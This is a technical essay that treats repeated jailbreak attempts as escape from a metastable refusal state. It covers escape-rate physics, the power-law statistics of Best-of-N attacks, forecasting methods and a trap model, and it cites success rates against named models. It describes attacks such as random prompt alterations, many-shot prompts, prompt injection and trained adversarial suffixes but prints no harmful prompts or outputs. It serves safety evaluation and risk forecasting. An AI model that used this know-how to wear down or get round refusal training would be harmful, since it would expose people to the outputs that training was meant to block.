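# Modeling jailbreak success as escape from a metastable state

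## Escape rates and rare events, and how they map onto jailbreaks

Large language models produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. Their developers also train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce output it was trained not to produce. Some jailbreaks rely on clever wording, while others rely mostly on persistence. A persistent attacker may send the same request thousands of times with small random changes, fill a very long prompt with examples of a model complying, or keep a conversation going until the model behaves differently.

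One way to model persistent jailbreak attempts, borrowed from physics, is to treat refusal as a metastable state, which a system stays in for a long time but eventually leaves through random fluctuation. A jailbreak is then a rare escape over a barrier. Physicists and mathematicians have worked out in detail how long such escapes take and what the waiting time depends on. Similarly, developers of language models would like to know how many attempts a model withstands and how much that number rises with further training.

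### How a model comes to refuse

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) in a huge collection of text, which enables it to continue a text in the voice of almost any character. Post-training then teaches it to play one character, a helpful and harmless assistant whose habits include refusing harmful requests. This stage usually includes further training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning that rewards the answers human raters prefer, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026, *The Assistant Axis*).

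Post-training makes a model far more likely to refuse a harmful request, but the model still gives some probability to other responses. Because it picks each token by a random draw, it can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. An AI judge labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests drew different labels on different tries. Many of those changes were mild. In the model Larsen examined most closely, the least stable requests by far were for copyrighted text, where it is debatable whether compliance does any harm. Even so, for a good share of requests,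 one refusal is weak evidence that the next try will also be refused. Lu and colleagues looked inside models and similarly concluded that post-training steers a model toward the assistant character but "only loosely tethers" it there.

### A particle in a double well

The standard example of metastability is a particle in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them. The particle moves through a thick fluid. If the fluid's molecules didn't knock it about, it would slide downhill and stop at the bottom of whichever valley it started in. The starting points that lead to the same bottom make up that valley's basin. The knocks mostly cancel out, so the particle usually jitters near the bottom, but on rare occasions a run of knocks in the same direction carries it over the ridge. If the other valley is deeper, the particle will spend most of its time there in the long run, and the valley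 it started in was only metastable.

In symbols, the position x changes according to

dx = −V′(x) dt + √(2ε) dW

where V(x) is the height of the landscape at x, −V′(x) is the downhill pull, dW stands for the random knocks, and ε is their strength. In a physical system ε is proportional to temperature. The average rate of escape is approximately

rate ≈ A · exp(−ΔV/ε)

Here ΔV is the barrier, the height of the ridge above the bottom of the starting valley. The exponential part is the Arrhenius law, named after Svante Arrhenius, who justified it physically in 1889 for chemical reactions. Henry Eyring and Hendrik Kramers worked out the prefactor A in the 1930s and 1940s. For a one-dimensional landscape it equals √(V″(bottom) · |V″(top)|) / 2π, where V″ measures how sharply the ground curves. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) reviews the mathematics and notes that a full proof for landscapes of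 any dimension appeared only in 2004.

The escape rate depends mostly on the exponent. When the barrier is 10 times ε, the exponential factor is about 1 in 22,000. Halving the temperature without changing the landscape reduces the factor to about 1 in 485 million. The formula assumes that the barrier is high relative to the noise. When the two are of similar size, the particle escapes almost at once and the formula no longer applies.

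As the noise gets weaker, the probability that the particle is still in its valley after s times the average waiting time approaches exp(−s). This is the exponential distribution, which is memoryless, so a particle that has already stayed for an hour is no more likely to leave in the next second than one that has just arrived.

### Coin flips and Cramér's theorem

Large-deviation theory studies how fast the probability of an unlikely outcome shrinks as a system or sample grows. Insurance problems did much to shape it. The Swedish statistician Harald Cramér worked on the risk that a company's claims add up to far more than it expects. The central limit theorem, the source of the bell curve, describes the ordinary fluctuations of a large sum. Cramér (1938), in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, pointed out that for outcomes that lie further and further from the average as the sample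 grows, the theorem shows only the obvious result that their probability goes to zero, and not how quickly, which an insurer needs to know.

Cramér's theorem supplies the speed. Take the average of n independent draws, and assume that extreme values are rare enough in each draw. The probability that this average lands near some value s other than the expected one falls roughly as exp(−n · I(s)). The function I(s) is the rate function. It is zero at the expected value and positive everywhere else. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, it is

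I(s) = s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))

For a fair coin that comes up heads in only a quarter of n tosses, the formula gives I(0.25) ≈ 0.13, a value that also appears in *Introduction to Phase Transitions in Random Optimization Problems* (2007). The probability therefore shrinks as about exp(−0.13n), which is 2 in a million for 100 tosses. The exact probability of 25 heads is nearer 2 in 10 million, because the theorem gives the correct exponent but omits factors that change more slowly, much as the Arrhenius law omits A. A bell-curve approximation has 0.125 in the exponent, and by 1,000 tosses this small difference makes the estimate a few hundred times too high.

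Burenev, Cloete and colleagues (2025) point out in *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* that the formula is exact when the fraction of heads is 0 or 1. The probability of all heads is pⁿ, so I(1) = −ln p, and the probability of no heads is (1 − p)ⁿ, so I(0) = −ln(1 − p). If "heads" stands for a successful jailbreak attempt, then I(0) is the exponential rate at which the probability that every attempt fails decreases with the number of attempts.

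Freidlin–Wentzell theory, from around 1970, applies large deviation theory to whole paths of the particle in the valley. Each path has an action, which measures how far it departs from the natural downhill motion, and its probability falls exponentially with the action divided by the noise strength. Escapes almost always follow the path of least action, and the action of that path determines the exponent in the Arrhenius law.

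### What corresponds to what

Applied to language models, the picture needs a counterpart for each of its parts.

| | Particle in a double well | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position | The text so far, or the model's internal activations as it processes that text |
| Basins | The two valleys | Refusal and harmful compliance |
| Noise | Knocks from molecules | Random choice of tokens, and random changes to the request |
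| Barrier | Height of the ridge above the valley, relative to the noise | Minus the natural logarithm of the probability that one attempt succeeds |
| Time | Seconds | Attempts, examples or conversation turns |

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models a jailbreak as an escape from a safe basin to an unsafe one among the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads and writes), using a trap model with five parameters. For the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the average barrier was 0.72 before post-training and 4.40 in the version trained to follow instructions. The chance that a typical request succeeded on a given attempt was about 49% before post-training and 1.2% after. Biroli set the strength of the random changes separately for each model, so the comparison is not clean, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that post-training creates most of the barrier.

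*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "barrier" differently. The paper studies models that start from a completely masked answer and fill it in over many steps. It tracks the log-odds that the finished answer will be safe and defines the barrier as the lowest value those log-odds reach when nobody interferes. This barrier describes the weakest moment of a single run, whereas minus the logarithm of a success probability describes the whole attempt.

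The analogy needs the most care with temperature. For a single token, the match with physics is exact. The model gives each possible token a score z and chooses it with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the sampling temperature. This is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, with −z as the energy. For a whole answer, however, software applies the temperature to each token in turn, which generally does not give the same distribution as applying one temperature to complete answers, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. They construct a model that writes two tokens, in which raising the temperature can make the output less varied over part of the temperature range, because the first token determines how varied the second can be. A refusal often depends on its first few words, so the probability of a jailbreak is not guaranteed to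 follow the Arrhenius law as the temperature changes.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) introduced an attack that sends N randomly altered versions of one request, with scrambled letters or odd capitalization, and succeeds if any answer is harmful. These alterations are a separate source of noise that the temperature setting doesn't control. When the researchers sent a successful version again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. A good alteration improved the odds, but the result still depended heavily on luck in the sampling.

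### Three kinds of time

The unit of time depends on the attack. In a Best-of-N attack, time is the number of attempts, which are independent because the model retains nothing between them. If a request has a barrier of 5, each attempt succeeds with probability exp(−5) ≈ 0.0067, or about 1 in 148. The probability that the request survives n attempts is (1 − 0.0067)ⁿ, which drops below one half at n = 103. A 95% chance of success takes about 444 attempts. Each extra unit of barrier multiplies the required number of attempts by about 2.7, so a barrier of 10 takes roughly 15,300 attempts for a 50% chance. This arithmetic applies to a single request. A benchmark contains many requests with different barriers, so the overall fraction that survives can follow a power law instead of an exponential.

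Berglund's sketch of a proof of the Arrhenius law uses the same arithmetic. It divides time into long blocks and treats each block as a fresh attempt to leave the valley, with a small success probability p, so escape takes 1/p blocks on average. For a physical particle, mathematicians have to show that the blocks are nearly independent, which is true because the particle usually falls back to the bottom between attempts. Separate attempts on a language model need no such proof, since the attacker starts over each time. The attacker also stops once an attempt works, so strictly speaking nothing escapes.

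In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and then makes the real request. Extra examples change the probability that a single attempt succeeds. In the landscape picture, they tilt the ground so that the ridge gets lower. The number of examples does not correspond to the time the particle has to cross the ridge, because the model reads all the examples before it starts its answer, and no random draw takes place between them.

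Conversation turns come closest to a real path through time, because each answer becomes part of the text the model reads next, so an early accident can have lasting effects. Lu and colleagues followed such paths by measuring how far a model's activations were from those of the default assistant at each turn. In one conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the default assistant as the exchange went on, an example of persona drift. The match with the particle is still incomplete because the user also contributes something at every turn. This adds a steady outside push to the noise, and a model that gives way to a steady push has not necessarily escaped from a metastable state.

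### What a barrier model has to predict

Taking the negative natural logarithm of any success rate gives a barrier, so a rate of 0.67% becomes a barrier of 5. Because this works for any rate, fitting barriers to attack data is not evidence for a landscape with valleys and ridges. A barrier model is useful only if it predicts something that the fitted numbers do not already contain. It could predict the effect of temperature, results at larger budgets, the pattern of waiting times, or recovery after a disturbance.

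The sharpest prediction is about temperature. If a request has a barrier of 5 at temperature 1 and the plain Arrhenius law holds, its barrier at temperature 0.5 is 10, and the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance of success rises from 103 to about 15,300. Larsen's results only partly fit the general idea. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label varied between seeds rose, as expected, from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. But across the four models, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of answers. Larsen suspects that answers at high temperatures are often too incoherent to count as compliance. It is also possible that the models usually answer some requests at low temperature, especially those for copyrighted text, and that the extra randomness pushes these toward refusal. Either way, an average over many requests is a poor test of a law about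 individual barriers. Biroli's version is easier to test because it limits temperature's effect to one part of the barrier and predicts results at temperatures not used in the fit.

Biroli also fitted the model to at most 100 altered versions of each request and used it to predict the outcome of 10,000. A good forecast for more attempts is useful to a developer, but it is weaker support for the physics, because a purely statistical description of how success probabilities differ between requests might predict equally well.

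Waiting times are more informative about conversations than about independent attempts on a single request, where the memoryless pattern follows from the set-up. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applied survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, to multi-turn dialogues under adversarial pressure. The hazard, which is the probability of failing at the next turn given no failure so far, accelerated as the dialogue went on, whereas escape over a fixed barrier would give a constant hazard. This suggests either a barrier that shrinks during the conversation or gradual drift with no barrier. However, the failures were inconsistent answers, so the finding may not carry over to jailbreaks.

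Recovery is the most direct test of whether a basin exists, since a basin is by definition a region from which the system comes back. The nearest evidence so far is indirect. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on controversial topics. The debates ended in regions of style and content typical of each model, which they call "attractor-like basins". When they repeated selected debates with new random seeds, those debates ended in comparable regions. Pairing two different models pulled the conversations away from these basins, but the partner stayed until the end of the debate, so the study could not test whether a model would have gone back on its own. For jailbreaks, the experiment would be to push a conversation toward compliance for a few turns, return to ordinary requests, and check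 whether the model refuses as reliably as it did at the start.

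## Best-of-N attacks on frontier models: a power law from unequal prompts

Best-of-N attacks are a good first case for barrier models because researchers have counted the results of thousands of attempts per request. Hughes and colleagues published the first large set of counts in December 2024. The models they attacked are now several generations old, but later work on the statistics of repeated attempts still relies on their data and setup.

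### Ten thousand attempts per request

The researchers took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests for testing safety training. For each request, a program sent altered versions to the model at temperature 1 until a judge flagged an answer as harmful or the program had made 10,000 attempts. People then checked the flagged answers and counted an answer as harmful if it contained relevant information, even if incomplete.

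Within 10,000 attempts, the attack succeeded on 89% of the requests for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single attempt with the original wording had succeeded on 0.6% of the requests for Claude and none for Gemini. Against some models, much of the gain came in the first 100 attempts, which succeeded on 41% of the requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for GPT-4o. Those 100 attempts cost only $9 on GPT-4o.

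Resending the original wording worked much less well. With 500 attempts per request on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, altered text succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as unaltered text. Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the attack's success rate by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of the useful noise therefore came from the alterations.

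The repeat success rate of about 20% varies by modality, from roughly 30% for text to 15% for audio. Hughes and colleagues also looked for features that set the successful alterations apart and found no significant ones. Success seems to depend more on repeated chances than on finding a particular alteration, so it is reasonable to treat each attempt as a random draw with some fixed chance of success. An attacker can raise that chance by adding a many-shot prompt, which on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the number of attempts needed for a given success rate more than twentyfold.

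Hughes and colleagues then fitted a curve to the attack success rate (ASR) after N attempts:

−ln(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

This is a power law, which plots as a straight line with steepness b on logarithmic axes. Once most requests have been jailbroken, −ln(ASR) nearly equals survival, the share of requests still refused. At a success rate of 90%, for instance, the two are 0.105 and 0.10. In that range, survival falls as N^(−b), so each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor.

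The fit was good enough to be useful for forecasting. From the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate at the end of the full run, which was 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. Their predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio) and were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates. A few curves also flattened near the end. The researchers attribute this to the judge, which sometimes accepted an answer that people later rejected, so the program stopped trying that request.

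### Repeated attempts on newer models

There is less evidence for current models, partly because few developers publish results by number of attempts. In mid-2026 the technology news site VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers. Anthropic gave success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta gave no breakdown by number of attempts. These figures concern prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Prompt injection differs from Best-of-N, but the attacker can repeat it in the same way.

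The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

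*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports a test closer to the Best-of-N attack. Franco disguised each of 7,826 harmful requests in six fixed ways, such as encoding the text, and sent every version to Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. Of about 47,000 attempts on each model, 0.17% succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt in response to the target's answers were much more successful, working on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5.

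Simple disguises thus seem to work far less often than they did in 2024, but Franco's rates are not comparable with the 89% for GPT-4o because they are averages per attempt, with each disguise tried only once per request. Such an average is also not enough to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. If every request had a 0.17% chance of succeeding on each attempt, about 82% of them would succeed at least once within 1,000 attempts. But if 0.17% of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the success rate would stay at 0.17% no matter how many attempts were made.

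### Why one escape rate does not fit

Survival falls exponentially for a single request, and it would do the same across the whole benchmark if every request had the same barrier. In the published figures, it falls much more slowly. The attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100, whereas a fixed rate of 4.7% per attempt would give 38% and 99%. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the attack still failed 21% of the time after 200 attempts, whereas a fixed rate of 17.8% per attempt would put the chance of that at about 1 in 10¹⁷.

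*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in repeated attempts at mathematics problems as in repeated jailbreaks. The average success rate follows a power law in the number of attempts, even though independent attempts at any one problem must produce an exponential. The paper's plots show exponentials for individual problems and a power law for the average of the same data.

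The mathematics data are cleaner evidence because they include 10,000 independent attempts at every problem. The jailbreak program stopped at the first success, so each request has at most one success and its true success rate is hard to estimate. The program also made its attempts in batches of 60. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that these attempts are not fully independent, but they consider the effect on their argument minor.

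### Where the power law comes from

Some requests are easier to jailbreak than others. The easy ones succeed within a few attempts, so as the budget grows, the remaining requests are increasingly those with tiny success probabilities, and their number shrinks slowly. A sum of many exponentials that decay at different rates can look nothing like an exponential.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved exactly when such a sum becomes a power law. Let f(p) describe how success probabilities are spread over the requests, so that f is large where many requests have a probability near p. Their first theorem concerns requests that are very hard to break. If, for p close to zero,

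f(p) ≈ C · p^(b−1)

then for large N

−ln(ASR) ≈ C · Γ(b) · N^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. In words, if the spread of success probabilities is itself a power law near zero, the average success rate follows a power law in the number of attempts, and the same b appears in both.

The second theorem is the converse. If −ln(ASR) ≈ A · N^(−b) for large N, then, under mild conditions, f(p) must be close to (A/Γ(b)) · p^(b−1) near zero. If all requests have the same success probability, or if all the probabilities lie above some positive minimum, survival eventually falls exponentially rather than as a power law.

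Schaeffer and colleagues list exponents for text attacks that range from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o mini, with 0.312 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.395 for GPT-4o. Under the theorem, the share of requests with a success probability below some small x is proportional to x^b, where b is the exponent. When b is this small, many of the hard requests are extremely hard. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about half of the requests with a success probability below 1 in 1,000 are also below 1 in 10,000.

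Llama 3 8B was the one model that did not follow a power law. It fell to the attack faster than any power law would allow, which Schaeffer and colleagues explain by its lack of a tail of very hard requests. The attack could break the model on every request within the budget, so no such requests slowed the average down. Hughes and colleagues report a final success rate of 94%, not 100%, for what appears to be the same model, probably because people rejected some answers that the judge had accepted. The exception supports the theory, since individual requests to Llama showed the same exponential pattern as requests to the other models and only the spread of difficulty was different.

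### The same result from barriers

The theorems become easier to picture with barriers in place of probabilities. A request with barrier B survives N attempts with probability

(1 − exp(−B))^N ≈ exp(−N · exp(−B))

This expression changes abruptly around B = ln N. Requests with barriers a few units below ln N have almost certainly been jailbroken, while those with barriers a few units above it have almost certainly survived. The share of requests that survive N attempts is therefore roughly the share with barriers higher than ln N, which is 4.6 after 100 attempts and 9.2 after 10,000.

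Now suppose that the barriers are exponentially distributed with rate b. The share of requests with a barrier above B is then exp(−bB), and the average barrier is 1/b. Putting in B = ln N gives

exp(−b · ln N) = N^(−b)

which is the power law. The exact calculation averages the survival probability over all barriers and gives Γ(1 + b) · N^(−b) for large N, so the shortcut misses only a constant factor. This agrees with the first theorem, because exponentially distributed barriers correspond to f(p) = b · p^(b−1).

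For example, if b = 0.4, the average barrier is 2.5 and the first attempt succeeds on 29% of requests. The table compares survival in this case with survival when every request has the same 29% chance.

| Attempts | Survival with unequal barriers | Survival with equal barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 10 | 34% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 14% | 1 in 400 trillion |
| 1,000 | 5.6% | practically zero |
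| 10,000 | 2.2% | practically zero |

Equal and unequal barriers give the same success rate on the first attempt. With equal barriers, almost all prompts are broken within a few dozen attempts, whereas with unequal barriers the fraction of prompts still unbroken eventually falls by only a factor of 2.5 for each tenfold increase in attempts.

The example overstates the attacker's chances in one respect, because it includes requests that succeed almost every time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even the easiest requests often had only a 1% or 10% chance of success per attempt, which corresponds to a minimum barrier of 4.6 or 2.3. Adding such a minimum to every barrier delays the decline without changing its exponent. With a minimum of 4.6, an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to match the table's result for ten.

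Easier requests tend to succeed early, so those that remain are increasingly the hard ones. Among requests that have survived N attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is about b/N. In the example, this is 0.4% after 100 attempts and 0.04% after 1,000. Each request is still exactly as vulnerable as it was at the start, but someone looking for signs of escape dynamics could mistake this decline for the model becoming more resistant as the attack went on.

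### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

If the spread of success probabilities determines the whole curve, a developer can estimate that spread from a small test and calculate the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a method they call SABER. They assume that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 in which

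f(p) is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1)

The number α controls how many requests are close to unbreakable, and β controls how many are close to certain successes. For large N, this gives

1 − ASR ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

so α has the same role as b above. The exponential distribution of barriers is the special case β = 1.

To use the method, a developer makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes and finds the values of α and β that make those counts most likely. The version that did best in their tests then starts from the success rate measured at n attempts and uses only α to extend it:

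predicted ASR at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) · (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues tested twelve combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. They again used the 159 HarmBench requests, and made 10,000 attempts on each so they could check predictions against measured success rates. From samples of 100 attempts, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

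The baseline treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, so it assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. But a request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of failing in all of the first 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of failing in all of the first 1,000. For random alterations on GPT-4.1 mini, judged by HarmBench's classifier, the baseline predicted a success rate of 77.2% and SABER predicted 89.4%. The actual rate was 92.6%.

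This baseline is fairly easy to beat. The straight-line fit of Hughes and colleagues is a stronger competitor, but the SABER forecast was also more accurate than that fit in the settings where Feng and colleagues compared the two. Most of the remaining errors were underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety forecast.

The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption that does not always hold. It passed statistical tests in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, too many requests had success probabilities near 0 or 1 for a single Beta curve to fit well. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which some requests can never succeed, so the success rate levels off below 100%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed the same extension when they applied the method to their own data in *Depth, Not Breadth*, because a large share of their requests never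 succeeded in 100 attempts. A hundred failures are not enough to tell a request that will never succeed from one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. Whether the model includes the extension hardly matters for a forecast at 200 attempts, but it can determine the forecast at a million.

### When the weaker attack overtakes the stronger

Since two numbers describe each curve, one attack can be ahead at first and behind later. Feng and colleagues found such a reversal on GPT-4.1 mini between an attack that used random alterations and ADV-LLM, which used a language model trained to write suffixes that provoke harmful answers. The fitted values were α = 0.37 and β = 2.14 for random alterations, and α = 0.16 and β = 0.44 for ADV-LLM. These values imply the following success rates.

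| Attempts | ADV-LLM | Random alterations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% |
| 10 | 49% | 50% |
| 100 | 65% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 90% |

In the measurements, random alterations were ahead by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM's trained suffixes. The suffixes work very well on some requests and hardly at all on others, where further attempts help little. Random alterations start with a lower average chance of success but leave fewer requests with extremely high barriers. Once many attempts have been made, halving the number of requests that still fail takes about 6.5 times as many attempts with random alterations and about 76 times as many with ADV-LLM.

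The same reversal can occur between two models under the same attack, so a ranking based on one attempt per request may not hold against an attacker who tries many times. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the number of attempts needed to reach a stated success rate, as a form of safety margin. For random alterations on Llama 3.1 8B, they used 200 attempts per request to predict that 95% of requests would be jailbroken within 466 attempts, and the actual number was 484.

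### What the exponent measures

These calculations required only independent attempts and a particular spread of success probabilities, not a landscape, a basin or a path over a ridge. Power laws also appear in the mathematics problems, and nobody supposes that a model solving a problem is escaping from a metastable state. A power law in Best-of-N data is therefore evidence about how unequal the requests are, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model during an attempt.

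Requests do differ in difficulty, partly because of the requests themselves. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each one took and compared the rankings across models. The correlations were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, so a request that is hard to get past one model tends to be hard to get past another. The main exception was a Llama model with a defense called circuit breakers, which interferes with harmful processing inside the model. Its correlations with the other models were only 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that a different kind of protection changes which requests are hard as well as how hard they are.

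The exponent also depends on which requests are tested. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers aim for a wide range of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more likely to write about a striking pattern than a messy one. If a developer removed the tenth of HarmBench's requests that are hardest to jailbreak, the curve would bend downward at large numbers of attempts, even though the model would be the same. It makes sense to compare two models' exponents when they are measured on the same requests, with the same attack and judge, but b is not a fixed property of a model.

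The theorems describe what happens as N grows without limit, but the data stop at 10,000 attempts and so contain little information about barriers much above 9. Over that range, other distributions can produce curves that look almost like a power law. One candidate is a log-normal distribution of success probabilities, equivalent to a bell curve of barriers, which gives a line that bends slowly on logarithmic axes. Even in the original data, the line for GPT-4o curved slightly downward. Biroli also found that the success rate does not follow a fixed power law. A physical model of jailbreaks would therefore have to explain both the spread of barriers and the bend in the curve.

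## The trap model of Best-of-N attacks and its tests

In September 2026 Biroli proposed a model that derives the whole attack curve, including its bend, from a physical picture of a single attempt. Unlike a purely statistical description of unequal requests, the model also makes predictions about temperature and the activations inside the attacked model. It doesn't explain why some requests have higher barriers than others, because it assumes a particular spread of barrier heights.

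### A fixed part and a random part

In Biroli's picture, the path to a harmful answer crosses two obstacles between the safe basin and the unsafe one. The first, which physicists call entropic, is a narrow passage that few random paths enter and that a higher temperature doesn't widen. The second, which they call energetic, is a ridge across the passage that is easier to cross at a higher temperature. The ridge is rugged, and each random alteration of the request selects a different crossing point.

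For one altered request, the probability that a single answer is harmful is

p = min(1, exp(−α − η/T))

Here α is the fixed part of the barrier, which depends only on the request, and T is the sampling temperature. The random part, η, takes a new value for each alteration, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/β, where β also depends on the request. The "min" prevents probabilities above 1 and rarely matters in practice.

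For a typical request to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at temperature 1, the fitted values are α = 2.14 and an average η of about 8.1. The luckiest possible alteration, with η = 0, succeeds 12% of the time. The median alteration, with η = 5.6, succeeds about once in 2,300 tries. Yet the average success rate over all alterations is 1.3%, or one in 77, because the 12% of alterations with η below 1 account for two thirds of the successes.

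The average of exp(−η/T) over the exponential distribution is βT/(1 + βT). Taking minus the logarithm of the average success probability gives the request's effective barrier:

E = α + ln(1 + 1/(βT))

For the typical request, the barrier is 2.14 + 2.21 = 4.35. The random part averages 8.1 but adds only 2.21, because an attacker who keeps drawing new alterations soon finds some with a low ridge.

Resending one alteration works less well than trying many, because the barrier is the same for every answer. The typical request produces at least one harmful answer 73% of the time with 100 different alterations, but only about 31% of the time with 100 answers to a single random alteration. The model thus offers an explanation for why Hughes and colleagues found that altering a request works much better than repeating it.

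### The traps

The exponential distribution comes from the physics of glasses, disordered materials that take extremely long to reach equilibrium. *After equilibration* (2026) describes Jean-Philippe Bouchaud's minimal model of them. A system sits in a trap, escapes by thermal activation to a common threshold, and falls into a new trap chosen at random. Trap depths are exponentially distributed, with density (1/T_g) · exp(−depth/T_g), and the average time in a trap is proportional to exp(depth/T), where T is the temperature. Waiting times therefore follow a power law with exponent T/T_g. When T is below T_g, the average waiting time is infinite because a few very deep traps dominate it.

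Biroli's β corresponds to 1/T_g, and the same mathematics applies. For the typical Qwen request, βT is about 0.12, far below 1, so an attacker who picked one alteration and kept resending it until it worked would need infinitely many attempts on average. With a new alteration each time, the average is 77 attempts.

However, the attacked model lacks an important feature of the glass, which is aging. In Bouchaud's model, the longer the system has been evolving, the longer it typically takes to leave its current trap. A Best-of-N attack starts over with every attempt, so the attacked model cannot age, even though the success rate among surviving requests falls.

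The usual justification for exponentially distributed depths doesn't obviously apply either. *Anomalous diffusion, Localization, Aging and Sub-aging effects in trap models* bases it on extreme-value statistics, the mathematics of the largest or smallest of many random quantities. A glass settles into unusually deep valleys, and the depths of such extremes tend to have an exponential tail. Random alterations aren't selected for being extreme, so the exponential distribution is an assumption that needs to be tested against data.

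### Five numbers for a whole benchmark

To get from one request to a benchmark, Biroli assumes that α follows a bell curve across requests, and that ln β does too. Five numbers then describe a model under a given attack. The values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are:

| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| μ_α | Average fixed part of the barrier | 2.14 |
| σ_α | Spread of the fixed part between requests | 1.29 |
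| μ_β | Average of ln β (lower means higher ridges) | −2.09 |
| σ_β | Spread of ln β between requests | 1.11 |
| ρ | Correlation between α and ln β | −0.22 |

Under these assumptions, the effective barrier E roughly follows a bell curve with mean μ = 4.40 and spread σ = 1.76. With one answer per alteration, the attack curve depends only on these two derived numbers.

A request with barrier E survives N attempts with probability close to exp(−N · exp(−E)), as before. To find the share of all requests that survive, this has to be averaged over the bell curve. The integral has no simple exact form, but for large N a narrow range of barriers contributes nearly all of it. Let w be the solution of

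w · exp(w) = σ² · N · exp(−μ)

The barriers that contribute most lie near μ + w, and the surviving share is approximately

S(N) ≈ exp(−(w² + 2w) / 2σ²) / √(1 + w)

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, w is 2.66 after 1,000 attempts, so most of the requests that have not yet succeeded have barriers around 7.1, slightly above ln 1,000 = 6.9.

The steepness of the curve on logarithmic axes, which would be constant for a power law, is about

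w/σ² + w / 2(1 + w)²

Since w grows roughly like ln N, this local exponent keeps rising. Each tenfold increase in attempts raises the barrier an attacker can overcome by 2.3. Because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster and faster, each tenfold increase removes a larger fraction of the remaining requests than the one before.

The table sets the exponents from this formula beside the ones Biroli measured in a separate attack on the same model.

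| Attempts | Survival (formula) | Exponent (formula) | Exponent (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 61% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 300 | 19% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 7% | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 3,000 | 2% | 1.21 | 0.89 |

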